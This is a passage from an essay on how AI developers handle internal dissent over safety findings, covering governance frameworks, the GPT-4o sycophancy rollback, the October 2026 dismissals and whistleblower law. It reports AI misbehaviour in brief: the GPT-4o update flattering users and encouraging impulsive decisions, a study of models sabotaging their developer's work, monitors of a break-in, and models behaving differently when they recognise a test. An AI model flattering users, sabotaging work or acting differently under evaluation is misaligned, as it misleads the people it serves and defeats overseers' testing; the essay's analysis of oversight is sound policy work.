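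The main document in such a dispute is a risk report or a safety case, a structured argument that a model's risks are acceptably low. The developer's staff write it, and the developer's leaders normally decide whether to accept it.

OpenAI staff test a new model and report on its capabilities and safeguards. Under the company's *Preparedness Framework*, a panel of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group reviews that evidence and recommends safeguards. The Decoder noted when version 2 of the framework appeared in April 2025 that the group only gives recommendations. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision. A committee of the board can delay a major release until OpenAI has resolved its safety concerns (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI published a second framework in May 2026 to meet new legal requirements, but says the older one "remains the foundation" of how it manages the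 most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026).

OpenAI keeps an internal record of the advisory group's reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation. Anyone who thinks the company has broken the framework can report it under OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy. That channel is better suited to an employee who saw OpenAI skip a test than to one who thinks it ran every test but misread the results, which was roughly Marciniak's complaint about the FDA.

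Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Earlier versions tied specific safeguards to specific levels of capability, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI. Under those versions, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decisions. Version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a long section on risk reports, with rules for redactions and external review. In April, Anthropic let the Long-Term Benefit Trust approve the choice of external reviewers as well as request a review.

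Anthropic has also published criticism by its own staff. In October 2025 it released a pilot report on the risk that its models would sabotage its work, with a review by its Alignment Stress-Testing team, which looks for weaknesses in the company's safety arguments. The team agreed with the overall risk estimate but criticised some of the evidence and reasoning. This is the closest any of the three companies has come to publishing something like Marciniak's review, although the team did not reach a different conclusion.

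Google DeepMind introduced formal approval of safety cases in February 2025. A "corporate governance body" would review each one, and the company would make the model generally available only if that body approved (Google DeepMind, 2025). Google (2026) names a Launch Review forum within Google DeepMind as the body that approves model releases. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) adds a section on governance. A critique in the Frontier Risk newsletter, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls that section thin and objects that the company still relies on its own judgement, with little outside accountability.

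| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the safety argument? | Staff | Staff | Staff |
| Who reviews it? | Safety Advisory Group | Internal reviewers, and sometimes METR | An internal governance body |
| Who decides? | Chief executive or a delegate | Company leadership | The governance body and the Launch Review forum |
| Who can intervene? | A board committee | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Google's management |
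| Internal criticism in public? | Not usually | A staff review in 2025 | Not usually |

A dispute in February 2026 shows how much can depend on an internal panel's judgement. A watchdog group accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only to models that can work autonomously for long periods, and that this model had not shown that ability. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI relied on indirect tests and "internal expert judgments", including the advisory group's. But OpenAI has said that it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy.

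OpenAI may have been right about the model. But deciding that it lacked autonomy meant judging how to classify a case, much like deciding whether a "lung mass" was cancer. Outsiders cannot tell whether the panel was unanimous, because the public statement would probably have been the same if one member had strongly disagreed.

### The testers who disliked GPT-4o

OpenAI has described one case in which it overrode its testers and later regretted doing so. On 24 April 2025 it began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily, sometimes encouraging their anger or impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update four days later.

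The company explained the decision in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published that May. Its automated tests had looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but were mainly worried about its tone and style. OpenAI had not asked them to look for sycophancy specifically and had no test for it in its release process, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. It released the update because of the users' reactions and later admitted that this was the wrong decision.

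The user trial was poor evidence because sycophancy can make people rate a model more highly. OpenAI had also added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it thought had weakened another signal that limited flattery. A larger trial would have measured more precisely how much people liked the update, but would not have shown that they liked it partly because it flattered them.

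A calculation with invented numbers shows how much weight the testers' unease deserved. Suppose that one update in ten has a serious fault, and that testers feel uneasy about 80% of the faulty updates and 20% of the sound ones. Their unease then raises the chance of a fault from 10% to about 31%:

(0.1 × 0.8) ÷ (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.31

If 90% of sound updates do well in user trials but only 30% of faulty ones do, a good trial lowers the chance of a fault from 31% to about 13%. But if users enjoy the fault, a faulty update is as likely to do well as a sound one, so a good trial leaves the chance at 31%. That risk would justify delaying an update by a few days if nobody urgently needed it.

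The testers produced nothing as definite as a dissenting review. They had no written definition of the problem and no count of how often it occurred, so it is understandable that OpenAI trusted the numbers. The framework gave them little help, because the risks it tracked were biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. The testers' objections were not enough to stop the release. After users complained in public, OpenAI promised to start treating behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative.

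### The October 2026 dismissals

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Balesni had also worked on the investigation. Wang was a programme manager who had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases.

OpenAI says it fired the researchers for breaking its rules on sensitive information. On 9 October, it said a "thorough investigation" had found violations of clear policies (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). It also said it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). OpenAI did not connect the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face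 incident, and it said they "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* (2026) carried a Wall Street Journal story about the researchers' private messages. According to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI reportedly checked their personal phones and found Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, in which the researchers had turned on disappearing messages.

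In an open letter published on 8 October, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that they did not believe they had dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. They described the Hugging Face investigation as unprecedented and said OpenAI was still developing its policies as the work went on. Korbak says OpenAI told him, but never put in writing, that it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR. He says talking to METR was his job.

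Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to preserve monitorability, the ability to detect a model's misbehaviour by reading its chain of thought. He says he removed sensitive details before sharing material, kept his managers informed, and coordinated the work with board members and executives.

Wang says OpenAI gave a different reason in her case, that she had accessed an executive's email. The executive had given her access for recruiting, and the IT department did not remove it when she asked. According to the letter, she accidentally opened a sensitive email and told the executive within minutes. The three also deny leaking a story about the monitorability of OpenAI's Astra model to The Information, a technology news site.

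OpenAI and Korbak both describe a problem with how he handled communication, but they disagree about whether he broke a rule. Someone could break a confidentiality rule for good safety reasons, and a company could enforce a real rule more strictly against staff it found troublesome. To distinguish between these possibilities, an investigator would need the rules in force that summer, the messages, and evidence of how OpenAI had treated other employees who broke the same rules.

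Disappearing messages make this harder. They may have hidden a leak or been an ordinary precaution in a conversation about security, and they may have destroyed the evidence that would clear the researchers. OpenAI has also withheld its evidence, so nobody outside can check its claim of a pattern of misconduct. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) argues that for now AI companies alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents, and the same is largely true of their personnel decisions.

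Marciniak's dispute was over a number, and he left a document showing how he got it. The letter does not accuse OpenAI of suppressing a particular finding. It expresses concern that monitorability is getting worse and that OpenAI might use the writers' dismissal as an excuse to limit outside auditors. It asks OpenAI to keep the promise its chief executive, Sam Altman, made on 12 September to give independent evaluators continuing, employee-like access. It also asks for clear rules on how staff may work with outside safety groups. Such rules would help OpenAI too, because it could then name the rule an employee had broken.

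### Dissents that have become public

An earlier warning also came to light after the Hugging Face break-in. Twenty House Democrats wrote to OpenAI on 29 October. Citing the New York Times, they said that months before the break-in, two employees had told executives the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. According to the letter, the executives replied that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time.

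OpenAI later provided some evidence that the employees had been right to care about monitoring. Constantin reports that when OpenAI replayed the incident with new monitors, they flagged the break-in more than 30 hours ahead. A replay is an easier test than real use because the engineers who built the monitors already knew what had gone wrong. But the employees' warning was specific enough that the executives could have tested it at the time by adding monitoring to a few experiments and measuring the slowdown.

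Employees have changed some of their companies' decisions. *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) uses internal messages to describe how staff made Greg Brockman give way in a dispute that involved a company post on AI policy and politics. In 2024, OpenAI dropped contract terms that stopped former staff from criticising the company, after the contracts drew public attention. Neither case involved a disputed test result. No AI developer appears to have published an internal review that reached a different risk estimate from the official one and then changed the decision.

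Staff can also speak publicly without losing their jobs immediately. In October 2025 Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, criticised the company's legal tactics against the campaign group Encode and wrote that doing so was "possibly a risk to my whole career", Fortune (2025) reported. OpenAI disbanded the mission alignment team in February 2026 and made Achiam its chief futurist, according to The Next Web. By August he had left, Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reported. Those reports contain no evidence that his criticism caused any of these changes. The letter by Korbak and colleagues also mentions a petition about the pace of AI development that 394 OpenAI employees signed. A petition shows what staff believe but gives outsiders no data to check.

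Several other employees have said that companies fired them for raising concerns:

- Leopold Aschenbrenner, an OpenAI researcher dismissed in 2024, said the company told him that a security memo was why it fired him instead of giving him a warning. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI #8*, thought that this would amount to retaliation if it was true.
- An xAI engineer named Kim alleges in a lawsuit that the company fired him in September 2025, days before he was to present safety findings to its leaders. The law firm blog post *Former xAI Engineer Sues After Being Fired for Raising Grok Safety Concerns* summarises the complaint.
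- OpenAI fired a safety executive in early 2026 after she had opposed a plan to allow erotica on ChatGPT. The company said she had discriminated against a male colleague, which she called "absolutely false", KFGO reported.

These cases are concerning but cannot show how common retaliation is. Someone dismissed for misconduct has an obvious motive to blame a safety dispute, just as the employer has a motive to find misconduct. Employees who object quietly, lose the argument and keep their jobs rarely make the news. Some public dissent has also been too vague to test. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* warned readers not to expect dramatic allegations from a 2024 group of former staff.

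### What whistleblower law protects

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees of companies that build the most advanced models if they are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The company may not punish them for making certain disclosures, or use a contract to prevent those disclosures, when they are made to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate.

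The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public because of a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken SB 53, for example by not following its published safety framework. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

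The single-incident rule would exclude a harm spread thinly across millions of patients, like the one Marciniak suspected. It would also exclude the harm from an AI model that slightly worsened the judgement of hundreds of millions of people. A safety employee who reported that harm to the attorney general could not rely on the first ground, however strong the statistical evidence was.

The second ground is more promising for someone who disputes a risk report. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a reviewer who reasonably believed the official report was misleading could report that as a violation. The law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. Many disagreements between competent analysts would fall within that exemption, so the state might not act. But the reviewer's protection depends on a reasonable belief, so it could apply even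 if the reviewer was wrong.

SB 53 does not include METR or journalists among the people an employee may tell. Korbak probably counted as a covered employee because he had helped investigate a serious incident, but his conversations with METR would not be protected disclosures just because they concerned safety. Marciniak had broader protection in this respect, because federal law generally protects a government employee who reveals a substantial and specific danger to public health, even to a newspaper, unless a statute or secrecy order forbids the disclosure.

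| Rule | Who it protects | What they may disclose | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Staff responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Catastrophic danger or a breach of SB 53 | Attorney general, federal authorities, managers, colleagues who can investigate |
| California Labor Code, section 1102.5 | Employees in general | A suspected breach of law | Government bodies, managers, colleagues who can investigate |
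| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) Rule 21F-17 | Anyone whose contract or employer would impede them | A possible breach of securities law | The SEC |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (bill introduced in 2025) | Employees and contractors | Security lapses, breaches of federal law, or failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger | Federal authorities, Congress, managers |

The bill Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 would fill the largest gap. It would cover danger to public safety without requiring 50 casualties in one incident, and it would protect people in every state. It would also prevent employers from using contracts to remove these rights. But it would mainly protect reports to the authorities and managers, so a researcher who sent transcripts to an independent evaluator could still be at risk.

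SB 53 also requires large developers to give covered staff an anonymous way to report problems internally, update anyone who uses it monthly on the investigation, and inform directors at least quarterly. If a fired employee shows that a protected disclosure contributed to the firing, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired the employee anyway. Such a case could bring out the records missing from the October dispute, but it might take years, and because it would be about the firing, the court would not need to decide whether the model was safe.

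Confidentiality agreements are a separate obstacle. In July 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the SEC that the company's confidentiality agreements violated federal protections. AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, reports that Anthropic, like OpenAI, removed non-disparagement terms from its standard agreements and said it would not enforce existing ones against employees who raised safety concerns. Without those terms, a former employee can say that a model is dangerous but still cannot publish the confidential transcripts that would prove it. A federal trade-secrets law does allow people to give such material in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law.

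### Testing AI developers against Marciniak's conditions

An employee at an AI developer has some advantages that Marciniak lacked, but the most important ones depend on staying employed.

| Condition | Marciniak at the FDA | A safety reviewer at an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Full records for about half the trials | Often better access, which the employer can withdraw |
| Mandate | None for the recount | Some teams have one, individuals usually do not |
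| Protected record | A signed review that nobody could alter or remove | Company policy, with limited legal protection for reports |
| Neutral referee | None | Usually the company's leaders or board |
| Publication | Two years late, in another drug's file | At the company's discretion |

Access to data is the condition that AI developers meet best. A reviewer can read transcripts, change the grading rule and recount the cases, and may be able to ask the colleague who built the test about a strange result. But a developer can restrict a project to a few people, and a dismissed reviewer loses access to all of this at once. Korbak says a guard took his badge and walked him out of the building. The FDA could have moved Marciniak to other work, but the next reviewer could still have found his review and the patient records in a government file.

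Anthropic comes closest to giving staff a mandate to challenge an official safety conclusion. Its stress-testing team was assigned to criticise the official argument, so it did not need to persuade a manager that this was worth 90 days of work. But the company that assigns the team can also reorganise it. The Next Web reports that OpenAI moved safety work under the leadership of research in 2026. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, argues for building safety into research, which could help safety staff influence a model early. However, the person responsible for finding reasons to delay a model may then report to whoever has to finish it.

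An AI developer could follow the FDA's example with little effort by keeping a protected record of every signed objection to a risk report, along with the version of the transcripts and grading rule that the objector used. OpenAI's record of its advisory group's reasoning is a start, but the group's summary may leave out an objection from someone who is not a member. Without a fixed copy, a reviewer who leaves the company may be unable to show what the objection was.

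No company has a fully neutral body to judge safety disputes. The OpenAI directors who can delay a release are more independent than the executives because they are supposed to oversee management, but they are also responsible for the company. Anthropic's trust is further removed because its members are not supposed to have a financial stake in Anthropic. It can bring in outside reviewers, but it has no obvious duty to do so when a single employee asks. A modest improvement would be to require an outside review when, for example, three members of the safety staff sign an objection, which would also limit frivolous requests.

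Publication is the weakest condition. SB 53 requires large developers to publish frameworks and summaries of some risk assessments, but no statute requires them to publish an employee's dissent. The FDA did eventually release Marciniak's review, and readers could check his calculations. Anthropic's 2025 internal review shows that a developer can publish criticism without revealing much about its models. But that criticism supported the company's conclusion, and such criticism is easier to publish than criticism that contradicts it.

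### How far to trust the insiders

Unlike Marciniak, insiders can repeat the experiment, often within days, and this largely answers Unger's objection about fishing expeditions.

Suppose that 50 researchers each compare two versions of a model on 20 kinds of bad behaviour, and the versions are equally safe. At the usual 5% threshold, about 50 of the 1,000 comparisons will look statistically significant by chance, and in about 25 of them the new version will look worse. A researcher could sincerely write an alarming memo about any of those 25. If the company reruns the 25 tests with fresh prompts, chance alone will make the new version look significantly worse again in about 2.5% of them, or less than one test on average. A real and fairly large increase in bad behaviour would usually appear again.

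The rerun must change whatever could have caused an error in the first test. If an automatic grader mislabels a harmless shortcut as deception, it will do the same on fresh prompts and repeat the false alarm, so people who don't know which version produced each transcript should grade a sample. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, and repeating the test would not reveal that.

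Insiders should also be taken seriously because they know the system. Korbak had worked on why monitorability fell in OpenAI's Astra-class models, which outsiders could hardly study without the training records. The two employees who warned about monitoring knew what OpenAI was not recording, which an outside evaluator would have had difficulty noticing even with every existing transcript.

But insiders may be biased. Many own shares in the company, so they profit if a release goes well, and they may hesitate to criticise friends. Others joined because they already feared AI, and may see danger in an ambiguous result, as Marciniak may have done after the LIFE trial. His charge of bias in the rosiglitazone trial, which Duke's review did not support, suggests that a dissenter's suspicions can be mistaken.

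A developer also has good reasons not to let any employee stop a release. Some models help defend against cyberattacks or support medical research, so delay can do harm, and someone on a large safety team will always object. OpenAI is also right that it needs to trust the people who handle its secrets. These are reasons to leave the decision with someone accountable for the whole company, but not to let the same person decide whether anyone may examine the objection, especially when the release earns the company money and a rerun would take a few days.

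The GPT-4o case suggests a fair way to divide the burden. The testers could not define what bothered them, so OpenAI could fairly have asked them to try. They might have written down what excessive agreement looked like, and another team could have graded a few hundred answers from the old and new versions without knowing which was which. If the rates of excessive agreement had been similar, OpenAI could have launched with more confidence. If the new version's rate had been much higher, the company could have weighed that result against the thumbs-up ratings before sending the update to hundreds of millions of people.
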